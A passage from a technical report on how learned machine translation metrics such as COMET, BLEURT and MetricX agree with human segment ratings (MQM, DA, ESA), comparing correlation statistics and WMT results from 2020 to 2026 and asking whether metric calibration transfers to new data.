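# Learned translation metrics and human ratings of single segments: why they agree loosely, and whether metric calibration transfers

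## Human scores, metric scores and the question of how they relate

A machine translation metric is a program that gives a translation a quality score, so that developers can compare translation systems without paying people to read thousands of sentences each time. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character strings that a translation has in common with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source text. Since about 2020, many researchers have switched to learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings to predict the score a person would give. COMET and BLEURT are two of the best known.

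Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, and the agreement depends on whether they compare whole systems or single segments. A system is any source of translations, whether a translation model, a commercial service or a human translator, and its score is its average over a test set. A segment is the unit that raters score, usually a sentence but often a paragraph in recent tests. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate output from the 2020 round of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. For English–German, the metrics entered that year had a mean rank correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.64 on system averages and 0.23 on single segments, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

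Averaging accounts for part of the difference. In the same English–German data, the seven machine systems had mean penalties between 2.0 and 3.0 error points per segment, while a single segment could get anything from 0 to 25. Suppose that a metric's score, converted into those points, typically misses the experts' score by 4. The metric is then no help in deciding whether a single segment deserves a 2 or a 3. Over the 1,418 segments of the test set, however, independent misses of that size average out to about 4/√1418 ≈ 0.11 points, well below the gap between the best and the worst machine system. This holds only if the misses are independent across segments. If a metric consistently overrates one system's output, averaging does not remove that bias.

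So a metric can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single sentence. The first question is why segment scores agree so loosely. The second, more practical question is whether someone can fit a function that converts a metric score into an expected human score, then reuse it on new systems, raters or languages. Both answers depend on what the two scores are and how people and networks produce them.

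### How raters arrive at a score

The most detailed human scores come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for marking translation errors. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a rater reads each segment in the context of its document, highlights every error, and gives it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local conventions such as date formats) and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead the reader. Raters can also use a neutral label for remarks that reflect only their taste.

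Fixed weights then turn the marks into a number. The penalty is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 0 for a neutral remark. Minor punctuation errors, such as a misplaced quotation mark, have a penalty of only 0.1 because they are easy to fix automatically, but a missing comma that changes the meaning is a major error and gets 5. If a translation is too garbled or too unrelated to the source for anyone to list its separate errors, the rater marks the whole segment as a non-translation, which has a fixed penalty of 25 points. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10 on resampled data, because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart.

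For example, suppose a German notice says that a doctor's practice will not reopen until Monday and that patients should phone beforehand. A system translates it as "The practise opens only on Monday again; please call afterwards." One rater marks the misspelt "practise" as minor, the clumsy word order as minor, and "afterwards" as major, because it reverses the instruction. The penalty is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. A second rater overlooks the spelling and gives 6. A third marks only the spelling and "afterwards", both as minor, and gives 2. Freitag and colleagues had three raters per segment and took the mean, which here is 5. Raters do differ this much on single segments, and the variation carries over to a metric designed to predict one rater's score.

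In this report, MQM penalties are positive numbers, where 0 is perfect and higher is worse. Many datasets store the same score with a minus sign, so a penalty of 7 appears as –7. WMT's (2025) rules for its metrics task use the negative form and set no upper limit on the penalty. Freitag and colleagues had capped the number of marked errors at five per segment, which limited the penalty to 25. Under the 2025 rules, six major errors give a penalty of 30 while an untranslated segment still gets 25, so a long paragraph with scattered mistakes can score worse than one left untranslated.

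Direct assessment (DA) is much simpler. The rater reads the translation and gives it a single score from 0 to 100, without marking anything. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate that an MQM rating can cost up to ten times as much per segment, partly because it needs trained experts. WMT therefore has DA scores for nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts, but MQM scores for only a handful.

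The two methods can disagree about the same text. One of the ten English–German "systems" in Freitag and colleagues' study was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. WMT's raters, who scored from 0 to 100, ranked it last after their scores were adjusted to a common scale. The MQM raters ranked it third, behind the two ordinary human translations and ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues attribute the difference to less expert raters favouring literal translations, which are easier to check.

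Error span annotation (ESA), introduced by Kocmi and colleagues, sits between the two. The rater first marks major and minor errors, without categorizing them, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes WMT's 2025 guidance, which labels 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect". For 2026, WMT kept the 0 to 100 scale but showed the rater three systems' translations at once (WMT, 2026).

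An overall score avoids two problems with adding up errors. First, the total penalty grows with the length of the text. Two major errors take off 10 points, and if the same text is repeated with the same errors, the penalty is 20, although the quality has not changed. Second, one mistake can be counted twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a system translating into German rendered "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the verb for typing something in. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked two places for one mistake, but the overall score was a fairly lenient 70.

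Scores are also distributed differently on the two scales. MQM penalties cluster near 0, with a long tail of bad segments, while ESA scores spread across a fixed range. A metric that closely tracks one may not have a linear relationship with the other.

### How a metric arrives at a score

COMET, introduced by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), takes the source, the translation and the reference as input. It builds on XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder that has learned to fill in masked words in text from many languages. The encoder splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Each layer produces its own embedding of the token, and COMET combines these in a weighted mix, with weights learned in training. It then averages over the tokens to get one vector for each text, $\mathbf{v}_s$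 for the source, $\mathbf{v}_t$ for the translation and $\mathbf{v}_r$ for the reference.

COMET does not compare the three texts word by word. It builds one long vector out of products and differences:

$$\mathbf{x} = [\,\mathbf{v}_t;\ \mathbf{v}_r;\ \mathbf{v}_t \odot \mathbf{v}_s;\ \mathbf{v}_t \odot \mathbf{v}_r;\ |\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{v}_s|;\ |\mathbf{v}_t - \mathbf{v}_r|\,]$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the semicolons join the pieces end to end. The source vector is used only in comparison with the translation. Rei and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding it on its own. A small feed-forward network, the regression head, turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a single number, the score.

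The human ratings come in during training. For each of $N$ rated translations, the network computes a score $\hat{y}_i$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared distance from the rating $y_i$:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

The first COMET models were trained to predict how much editing a translation needed, or an in-house MQM score on about 12,000 customer-support messages. For WMT 2020, Rei, Stewart and colleagues trained a version with a larger encoder on DA ratings (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). DA ratings have remained the main training data. COMET-22, a later version that is still a standard baseline, was trained on DA ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019 and on one other corpus.

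The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating of all the translations the network cannot distinguish. If half of them deserve 90 and half deserve 50 because of an error the network cannot detect, the best prediction for each is 70, which is 20 points off in every case. The prediction is also an average of DA ratings, from the systems and raters of the training years. Even a flawless predictor of those ratings would not reproduce an expert's MQM penalty.

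BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses the reference and the translation, but not the source. The original model covers English only. It joins the two sentences into one sequence and passes it through the encoder BERT, so the embedding of each word can depend on the words of the other sentence. COMET, by contrast, compresses each text separately before comparing them. A linear layer then computes BLEURT's score from the vector $\mathbf{v}$ of a special token at the front of the sequence, $\hat{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{v} + b$. Training again minimises squared error on human ratings.

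Sellam and colleagues had few human ratings for training BLEURT (their smallest training set had 5,360 records), so they first trained it on synthetic data. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and altered them automatically by masking words and letting BERT fill the gaps, by translating into another language and back, and by deleting words. This gave about 6.5 million sentence pairs, on which BLEURT learned to predict signals that required no human ratings, such as word overlap and whether one sentence logically follows from the other. They also wanted to address what they called quality drift. As translation systems improve, a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Any function fitted to old scores could have the same problem.

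A metric needs no reference if its network compares the translation with the source directly. For a first reference-free COMET, Rei and colleagues removed the reference from the input and shrank the regression head to match. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) instead joins source and translation into one sequence, much as BLEURT joins reference and translation, and encodes them together. It mixes the encoder's layers and feeds the first token's vector to a two-layer regression head. An early training stage, on 657,000 DA-rated translations, uses references as extra data, but later fine-tuning uses only source and translation. Some versions also learn to label each word as correct or wrong. *xCOMET* (2023) extends this with one head that scores the sentence and another that marks error spans.

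Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built MetricX-25 by converting Gemma 3, a large language model that normally generates text, into an encoder. They used the open 12-billion-parameter version. The converted model averages the embeddings of all tokens and passes the result to a regression head. Its input names the two languages and contains the source, the translation and, where one exists, the reference. The input ends with a label for the type of score wanted, MQM or ESA.

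Juraska and colleagues trained the network in two stages. They first used DA scores standardised as distances from the mean, which made strict and lenient scoring comparable. They then used equal shares of DA and MQM data, with the DA scores rescaled to the range of MQM penalties and labelled as ESA, which uses the same 0 to 100 scale as DA. Both stages included some artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because ordinary test data contain too few. The label lets one network predict both kinds of human score about as well as separate networks do. Juraska and colleagues also removed the old ceiling of 25 on the network's output, since long segments can now exceed it. On English–German data from 2024, the network still ordered only about 55 percent of pairs of translations of the same segment as the experts did.

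A language model can also be prompted to judge translations without any training on ratings. The prompt contains the source, the translation, sometimes a reference, and instructions that resemble a human rater's guidelines, and the model returns a score or a list of errors. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant of the GEMBA-ESA prompt that includes a few worked examples in several languages and requires an answer in a fixed machine-readable format. If the model lists errors with severities, a penalty can be calculated with the MQM weights exactly as it is for a human rater.

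Lavie and colleagues found that judges of this kind led the 2025 rankings for comparing systems but trailed simpler reference-based metrics on single segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that they clearly outperformed COMET-22, xCOMET and chrF in the 2026 round. But if a judge's scores have never been fitted to human ratings, there is no particular reason to expect them to follow the human scale, and it may give 80 to a translation that a rater would give 60.

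### Correlation and calibration

The usual measure of how closely two sets of scores move together is the Pearson correlation. For segments $i = 1, \dots, n$ with metric scores $m_i$ and human scores $h_i$, and with $\bar m$ and $\bar h$ as the averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

The numerator is large when translations with an above-average metric score also have an above-average human score. The denominator removes the units and keeps $r$ between –1 and 1. A value of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line. MQM penalties are higher for worse translations, so a good quality metric has a negative $r$ with them, and researchers usually flip the sign of $r$ before publishing it.

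Because the formula subtracts the averages and divides by the spread, $r$ does not depend on the scale of the scores. For example, if four translations have ESA scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and a metric gives them 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, the numerator and denominator are both 5, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet reading 0.75 as "75 out of 100" overestimates the worst translation's score by 45 points. The function $h = 400m - 270$ converts every metric score to the matching ESA score without changing the correlation.

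Calibration means estimating such a function, $g(m)$, from translations that have both a metric score and a human score. The function gives the average human score of translations with metric score $m$, and it may be a straight line or a curve. Training can also make a metric correlate with human scores without calibrating it to them. Rei and colleagues trained two COMET regression models and a COMET ranker, which learned only to place the better of two translations closer to the source and the reference. On segments translated out of English, the ranker ordered pairs better than both regression models in seven of eight languages, though nothing in its training tied its scores to a human scale.

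"Calibration" can be confusing here because WMT uses the word for setting a tie threshold, not for converting a metric score such as 0.75 into a human score such as 30. WMT's main segment-level statistic in 2025 was pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, the share of translation pairs that the metric and humans order the same way, with ties counted. Human scores often tie exactly, for instance when two translations have no marked errors, but neural metrics' decimal scores almost never do. The procedure therefore chooses a threshold and treats metric scores closer together than that as equal.

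Fitting a function to a metric's scores cannot add information that the metric lacks. If a least-squares line is fitted to metric and human scores with correlation $r$, the human scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times their original one. At $r = 0.4$ that factor is 0.92, so knowing the metric score reduces the spread by only 8 percent. The predictions also cluster near the average, so a disastrous translation is predicted to score only somewhat below a middling one. But a least-squares line always passes through the point defined by the two averages, so on the data used to fit it, the mean prediction equals the mean human score however weak the correlation. A calibrated metric can therefore predict the average score of a thousand sentences correctly even when it is nearly useless for predicting the score of a single sentence.

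That guarantee does not hold on new data. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* that metric scores can shift for reasons unrelated to the translations. The same English–German output averaged 0.796 under an outdated version of the COMET software and 0.837 under a current one, while the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. When they retrained COMET without the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, the average score for an unchanged English–Chinese test set rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Discarding the highest quarter lowered it to 0.751. A function fitted to predict human scores from one of these versions would give wrong results with another. Using the same software and model throughout removes that problem, but a function fitted in advance also works only if translations with the same metric score receive, on average, the same human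 score in the new data as in the old.

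## How agreement on single segments is measured, and what has been found

Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, doubted that this condition would hold. They wanted to predict the average MQM penalty that one rater would give to a system's whole test set from that rater's scores on only part of it. A metric with a known conversion into penalties would have made that easy, so they examined how closely metric scores and MQM penalties were related.

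Saldías and colleagues used Freitag and colleagues' expert ratings of WMT 2020 news translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Six raters worked on each language pair, and each scored every system's output for about half of the documents, roughly 710 segments per system for English–German and 1,000 for Chinese–English. For each metric, Saldías and colleagues computed a separate Pearson correlation for each combination of rater and machine system (42 combinations for English–German, 48 for Chinese–English) and averaged the results.

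They kept the ten WMT 2020 metrics with the highest averages. Even these averaged only 0.279 to 0.410 for English–German and 0.425 to 0.465 for Chinese–English. The table shows the COMET and BLEURT models that appear in both lists. COMET-2R is a variant of COMET, COMET-QE is reference-free, and BLEURT-extended is a multilingual version of BLEURT.

| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
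| BLEURT-extended | 0.410 | 0.460 |
| COMET-2R | 0.379 | 0.452 |
| COMET-QE | 0.358 | 0.465 |
| COMET | 0.349 | 0.433 |
| Length of the translation | 0.223 | 0.439 |

The last row uses text length in place of a metric. MQM penalties grow with the length of the text, so length alone predicts them to some degree. For Chinese–English it did better than three of the ten metrics, including COMET. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variance in penalties that a straight line can account for: 19 percent for length and 22 percent for COMET-QE, the best metric. COMET-QE may still measure more than length, but length reaches a correlation of 0.44 on these data without any information about what the sentences mean.

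Saldías and colleagues also plotted COMET scores against penalties for English–German, with one point per segment and a fitted line in each panel. Some panels show one rater's scores for different systems, and others show different raters' scores for the same system. The points scatter widely, the relation is not linear, and a few segments with the worst possible penalty lie far from the rest. The slope also varies between systems and between raters. Saldías and colleagues concluded that calibrating a metric in advance, on data from other raters and systems, was "likely to be ineffective" for their problem.

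The slope of a least-squares line predicting human scores from metric scores is $r \cdot s_h / s_m$, where $s_h$ and $s_m$ are the standard deviations of the human and metric scores, so it can change even when the correlation $r$ does not. Suppose $r = 0.4$ and $s_m = 0.1$. If one rater's penalties have a standard deviation of 3 and another's have 6, the slopes are 12 and 24 (ignoring the sign). A drop of 0.1 in the metric score then predicts 1.2 more penalty points from the first rater and 2.4 more from the second, even if both rank the translations in the same order.

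So the inference is reasonable, but the plots can't show whether it is correct. They cover one metric on one language pair, and a handful of 25-point segments alone can change the slope of a line. Predicting one rater's average for one system is also harder than predicting the mean of several raters, whose habits partly cancel out. Most importantly, the plots show differences in slope but don't measure prediction error. To find out how much accuracy is lost by calibrating in advance, someone has to fit the function on one set of ratings and measure its error on another.

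All ten correlations are higher than the average of 0.23 that Freitag and colleagues found on the same English–German ratings, but that average was a rank correlation and included the weaker metrics. The choice of statistic matters a good deal, mostly because it determines which translations are compared with one another.

### Four statistics and the pairs they compare

Suppose $N$ systems have each translated $M$ source segments, and every translation has a human score and a metric score. The simplest way to measure agreement is to put all $N \times M$ translations in one list and compute a single Pearson correlation between the two scores, which is called pooled Pearson.

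Pooled Pearson correlation can be very high even for a metric that never gives the better translation of a sentence the higher score. Suppose two systems each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. The translations of the easy sentence have MQM penalties of 1 and 2, and a metric scores them 0.90 and 0.91. The translations of the hard sentence have penalties of 10 and 11, and the metric scores them 0.60 and 0.61. The pooled correlation is –0.99, or 0.99 once the penalties are negated so that higher means better. Yet for both sentences the metric gives the worse translation the higher score.

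Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, explain why this happens. They prove that the Pearson correlation of a list of scores equals the Pearson correlation of all the differences between pairs of scores in the list. The numerator, for example, satisfies

$$\sum_{i<j}(h_i-h_j)(m_i-m_j) = n\sum_{i}(h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)$$

where $n$ is the number of translations. In the example there are six pairs. Four of them compare a translation of the easy sentence with a translation of the hard one, and these contribute –10.78 to the sum on the left. The two pairs that share a source contribute +0.02. Pooled Pearson is therefore almost entirely a measure of whether the metric can tell the hard sentence from the easy one.

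The 2022 correlations have this property even more strongly, because each covers a single system and so compares only translations of different sources. This is partly why length did so well.

Within-segment Pearson removes the problem by computing a separate correlation for each source and averaging over the sources. In the example it is –1 after the change of sign, which is correct. But each correlation is usually based on fewer than 30 translations, and the average gives every source the same weight. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that error alone determines the sentence's correlation, which counts as much as the correlation for a sentence with penalties from 0 to 25. If all the scores for a sentence are equal, the correlation is undefined.

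Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration also compares only translations of the same source, but it counts the pairs that the metric gets right, including ties. Suppose three translations have penalties of 0, 0 and 5 and metric scores of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.70. Without a tie threshold, the metric gets two of the three pairs right, because it scores the two perfect translations differently. With a threshold of 0.05, it gets all three right, because a difference of 0.02 counts as a tie.

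Accuracy counts every misranked pair of translations equally, however large the difference between their penalties. Reversing translations with penalties of 0 and 1 lowers a metric's accuracy as much as reversing translations with penalties of 1 and 25.

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), Dilanni and Deutsch's own proposal, keeps the sizes. It takes the differences $\Delta h$ and $\Delta m$ between every two translations of the same source, puts the differences from all the sources in one list, and computes one correlation. Each pair enters in both directions, so the average difference is zero and the formula becomes

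$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h\,\Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

If every source has the same number of translations, PDP can be computed more simply by subtracting the average for its source from each score, then computing pooled Pearson on the results. The difficulty of the source therefore has no effect, and a sentence whose translations have very different scores counts for more than one whose translations score nearly the same. In the example, PDP is again –1 after the change of sign. However, a single extreme score can change PDP considerably.

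To see which error categories most influence accuracy and PDP, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial perfect detector for each MQM category, which scored a translation by the penalty from errors in that category alone. They then ranked the categories by how well each detector's scores agreed with the total penalty. Under accuracy, this ranking correlated more strongly with how often a category occurs (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with the average penalty for its errors (0.30). Under PDP, it correlated more strongly with average penalty (0.74) than with frequency (0.40). A metric that detects many misplaced commas can therefore do well on accuracy even if it misses rarer errors that reverse the meaning.

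PDP also did better than accuracy in a test with human scores. For English–German in 2023, WMT had three rounds of expert ratings. Dilanni and Deutsch treated the second and third rounds as metrics and compared them with the first. PDP ranked them first and second among all the metrics, while accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

None of the four statistics depends on the scale of the metric's scores, so none tests calibration. Pooled Pearson is still the most directly relevant for someone who wants to convert metric scores into human ratings, because the conversion has to work for translations of many different sources. But part of that agreement may arise because translations of difficult sources get worse scores from both the metric and the human raters. A conversion function may therefore predict the average penalty for a difficult text quite well and still fail to show which of two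 systems translated it better.

### What a metric can score without reading the translation

Dilanni and Deutsch computed all four statistics for the metrics in the 2024 WMT round, using MQM ratings. The round included sentinel metrics, which are networks trained on human ratings like any other learned metric but given only part of the input. One receives only the source text, and another only the translation. If a sentinel scores well, the test is too easy or rewards the wrong thing. These are some of the English–German results:

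| | Pooled Pearson | Within-segment Pearson | Pairwise accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.459 | 0.404 | 0.530 | 0.443 |
| xCOMET, reference-free | 0.428 | 0.355 | 0.520 | 0.397 |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 | 0.381 | 0.482 | 0.322 |
| CometKiwi | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.467 | 0.288 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.332 | 0.372 | 0.486 | 0.281 |
| chrF | 0.142 | 0.220 | 0.431 | 0.192 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.306 | 0.298 | 0.517 | 0.223 |
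| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.429 | 0.000 |

The source-only sentinel never receives the translation, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its pooled Pearson is still 0.262, higher than CometKiwi's 0.229 and nearly twice chrF's. All of that agreement comes from predicting which sentences are hard to translate. Within-segment Pearson and PDP correctly put the sentinel at zero. COMET-22's pooled Pearson of 0.311 is not far above the sentinel's, but the difference doesn't measure how much of COMET-22's agreement depends on the translation, because correlations don't add up.

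The sentinel reaches its accuracy of 0.429 for a different reason. It ties every pair, which is correct whenever the human scores also tie, so 42.9 percent of the pairs in these data must have equal human scores. A metric can therefore reach 0.429 with no information about the translations, and chrF is barely higher at 0.431.

The translation-only sentinel shows the same weakness of accuracy. It cannot check a translation against the source, and Dilanni and Deutsch expected it to detect mainly fluency and style errors. Its accuracy of 0.517 is clearly better than that of COMET-22 and BLEURT-20, which also receive the source, the reference or both, but under PDP it falls well behind them.

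A metric's rank can depend heavily on the statistic. Of the 26 metrics in the full comparison, BLEURT-20 is sixth by within-segment Pearson, eighth by pooled Pearson, tenth by accuracy and thirteenth by PDP. xCOMET is among the top three on all four, but its PDP of 0.443 means that knowing the difference between two xCOMET scores narrows the spread of the differences between human scores by only about 10 percent. The 2024 figures don't measure progress since the 2022 study, because they cover different texts and systems and group the translations differently. But they give no sign that metric and human scores had become closely related.

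### The 2025 reversal

In 2025, WMT used pairwise accuracy again, on harder material and many more languages. Lavie and colleagues averaged the results over the 14 language pairs that had references, twelve of them scored by raters with ESA and two with MQM. The table shows the segment-level accuracies alongside the system-level scores.

| | Segment-level accuracy | System-level agreement |
|---|---|---|
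| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| CometKiwi | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.193 | 0.509 |

On single segments, YiSi-1 and chrF both ranked above every learned metric and every prompted language model, even though YiSi-1 was not trained on human ratings of translations and chrF only compares character strings. YiSi-1 compares the words of the translation and the reference by their embeddings and gives rare words more weight.

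Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and offer some possible reasons. They had deliberately chosen source texts that are hard to translate. The segments were paragraphs, so each language pair had fewer of them. The language pairs and the quality of the translations were more varied than before. Raters also scored only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF, which could have favored chrF and similar metrics. Lavie and colleagues also tried a different system-level statistic, but the string-based metrics did just as well.

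Ties probably explain some of the language models' poor results. A prompted model often returns round numbers such as 85 or 90, so many of its scores are equal. The tie threshold can turn small differences into ties, but it cannot separate equal scores. Human scores on the 0 to 100 ESA scale seldom tie, and every pair that the model ties but the raters separated counts as an error. Llama 4 Maverick had a segment-level accuracy of 0.176, lower than the sentinel that ties everything, although its system-level score was a respectable 0.730. Its scores for different systems were also very close together. A gap of 0.37 points between two system averages was enough for 80 percent confidence that human raters would find a significant difference, compared with 6.1 points for GPT-4.1.

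The WMT tables print these accuracies under the heading "Corr", but they are shares of pairs, not correlations. The accuracy that a useless metric would reach changes with the data. In the 2025 data, the source-only sentinel's 0.193 implies that about 19 percent of pairs had equal human scores. A metric that never tied and ordered the pairs at random would get half of the remaining 81 percent right, or about 0.40. For English–German in 2024, the same calculation gives only 0.29, and tying everything gives 0.43. COMET-22 rose from 0.482 to 0.539 between the two rounds, although the network was unchanged.

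rankedCOMET, one of the 2025 entries, shows why rescaling scores doesn't improve segment-level accuracy. It replaces COMET-22's scores with normalised ranks for each language pair, which keeps the translations in the same order. Its accuracy was therefore 0.539, the same as COMET-22's.

### Prompted models take the lead in 2026

WMT changed the statistic to PDP for 2026, and the ranking of metrics also changed. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official averages for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model that judged the translations without a reference, had an average PDP of 0.736. COMET-22 had 0.610, chrF 0.601, the largest xCOMET model 0.540 and CometKiwi 0.426.

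The new statistic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Dilanni and Deutsch applied PDP to the 2024 English–German data, the prompted judge GEMBA-ESA fell from seventh place to ninth. The models have also improved, which may matter a lot. In the 2026 table, a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.510, below chrF on the same translations.

xCOMET was a baseline in the task of marking error spans. WMT26 (2026) automatically converted entries in that task into quality scores by subtracting from 100 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. If xCOMET's 0.540 comes from this conversion, it understates how well xCOMET's own sentence score agrees with human ratings.

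COMET-22's PDP was nearly twice as high in 2026 as on the 2024 English–German data (0.610 against 0.322). The network is again the same, so the data must account for the change. One possible cause is the range of quality in the test set. Suppose that the difference between two metric scores, converted into human points, equals the human difference plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is $1.5/\sqrt{1.5^2+4^2} \approx 0.35$. If they have a standard deviation of 3, it is 0.60. The metric's error is the same in both cases, but the correlation is higher in the second because the human differences are larger relative to that error.

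The human scores had changed as well, because raters now worked on three translations at once, a method WMT calls contrastive ESA. Garland and Berger (2026), who entered the 2026 round, point out in *Pterodactyl* that nobody could know beforehand whether scores from this method would match those from ordinary ESA. They had to use older data to choose a cut-off score for error-free translations, and they picked a metric whose performance hardly changed when the cut-off moved a little over one that did slightly better at its best cut-off. Because the scale might have shifted, this was a sensible choice, and the 2026 results shouldn't be read as a continuation of the 2025 series.

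### How much a reference adds

The fairest way to judge how much a reference helps is to compare the same metric with and without one. In the 2024 English–German data, xCOMET's PDP was 0.443 with the reference and 0.397 without it. For MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25, the figures were 0.383 and 0.349. In 2025, MetricX-25's accuracy was 0.539 with the reference and 0.524 without it, and for TASER, a prompted reasoning model, the figures were 0.549 and 0.499. So a reference helps, but only modestly. The gap between COMET-22 and CometKiwi is often larger, but those are different networks with different encoders, so the reference isn't the only difference between them.

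In the 2022 study, the reference-free COMET-QE had slightly higher correlations than COMET for both language pairs. Those correlations were computed across translations of different source texts, where a metric benefits if it can predict which sources are difficult, and a reference may matter less.

A poor reference can also lower a metric's agreement with human ratings. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference alone in first place with three in which they ranked it in the middle. System-level agreement was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the three pairs with weak references for YiSi-1 and chrF, and 0.04 lower for COMET-22. For several language models that received no reference, agreement was higher in those three pairs, by up to 0.20.

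That last figure complicates the comparison, because reference quality cannot affect a metric that never receives the reference. Something else must differ between the two groups. The three pairs with weak references were English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, whereas the other group included Estonian and Icelandic, which small language models handle less well. Some of the losses of YiSi-1 and chrF may therefore also have other causes. Reference quality became a more pressing concern in 2026, because that round's references were machine translations that people had corrected or a program had selected, as WMT had announced in advance. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference may favour systems that resemble the one that produced the reference.

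Two language pairs in the 2025 round, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no references. TASER had the highest accuracy on them, 0.528, followed by MetricX-25 at 0.514. CometKiwi had 0.485, below the translation-only sentinel's 0.492, so CometKiwi got no visible benefit here from having the source text in its input.

Most uses of a metric involve choosing between translations of the same text, so one can also train a network to make that comparison directly. Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, in *PEAR*, present a reference-free metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts which is better and by how much. On the 2024 WMT data it did better than otherwise identical metrics that score one translation at a time. Its output is a difference, so it can't be used on its own to determine whether either translation deserves a 60 or a 90.

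### Why averages agree better

GPT-4.1 ordered single segments worse than chrF in 2025, yet it was the best metric for comparing systems. To see how both can be true, split each score into a part that belongs to the system and a part that belongs to the segment. For system $k$ and segment $i$, let the human score be $h_{ki} = a_k + e_{ki}$ and the metric score $m_{ki} = b_k + f_{ki}$. Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the system's long-run averages, and $e_{ki}$ and $f_{ki}$ are the deviations on single segments. If the deviations are independent from one segment to the next, the covariance of the averages over $n$ segments is

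$$\text{Cov}(\bar h, \bar m) = \text{Cov}(a,b) + \frac{\text{Cov}(e,f)}{n}$$

and the variances shrink in the same way. On single segments ($n = 1$) the deviations dominate. As $n$ grows they fade, and what remains is the agreement between the two sets of system averages.

Averaging over more segments raises the correlation between metric and human scores, as an example with numbers close to the 2020 English–German data shows. The average penalties of the machine systems had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. We assume that the metric, converted into points, gets these averages exactly right, and that both human and metric scores for single segments deviate from them with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the human and metric deviations have a correlation of 0.4, the scores have a correlation of 0.40 on single segments, 0.62 on averages over 100 segments and 0.93 on averages over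 all 1,418.

If only the last assumption changes, so that the metric's system averages vary just as much but are unrelated to the true ones, the correlation on single segments is still 0.40. When scores are averaged over 1,418 segments, the correlation is 0.04. Two metrics can therefore have the same correlation on single segments even though one ranks systems almost perfectly and the other ranks them at random.

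The system-level column for 2025 uses soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the uncertainty of the averages. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value $p^H$, which expresses confidence that the first system is better than the second. The same test on the metric scores gives $p^m$. Soft pairwise accuracy is 1 minus the average of $|p^H - p^m|$ over all pairs. A metric that cannot distinguish the systems scores near 0.5, as the source-only sentinel did (0.509).

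Which metrics rank highest also depends on which systems take part. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, note that metrics sensitive to meaning rank highest when the systems differ mostly in how faithfully they convey the meaning, and that other metrics do when the systems differ mostly in fluency.

CometKiwi's system-level score in 2025 was 0.526, barely above the score of the sentinel, which reads no translations, although its accuracy on single segments was close to GPT-4.1's. Its errors evidently did not cancel out over a test set. Lavie and colleagues suspected that the cause was systems whose developers had tuned them to score well on metrics of this kind. Leaving those systems out raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770, but CometKiwi's only to 0.551.

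## Translation errors that learned metrics miss

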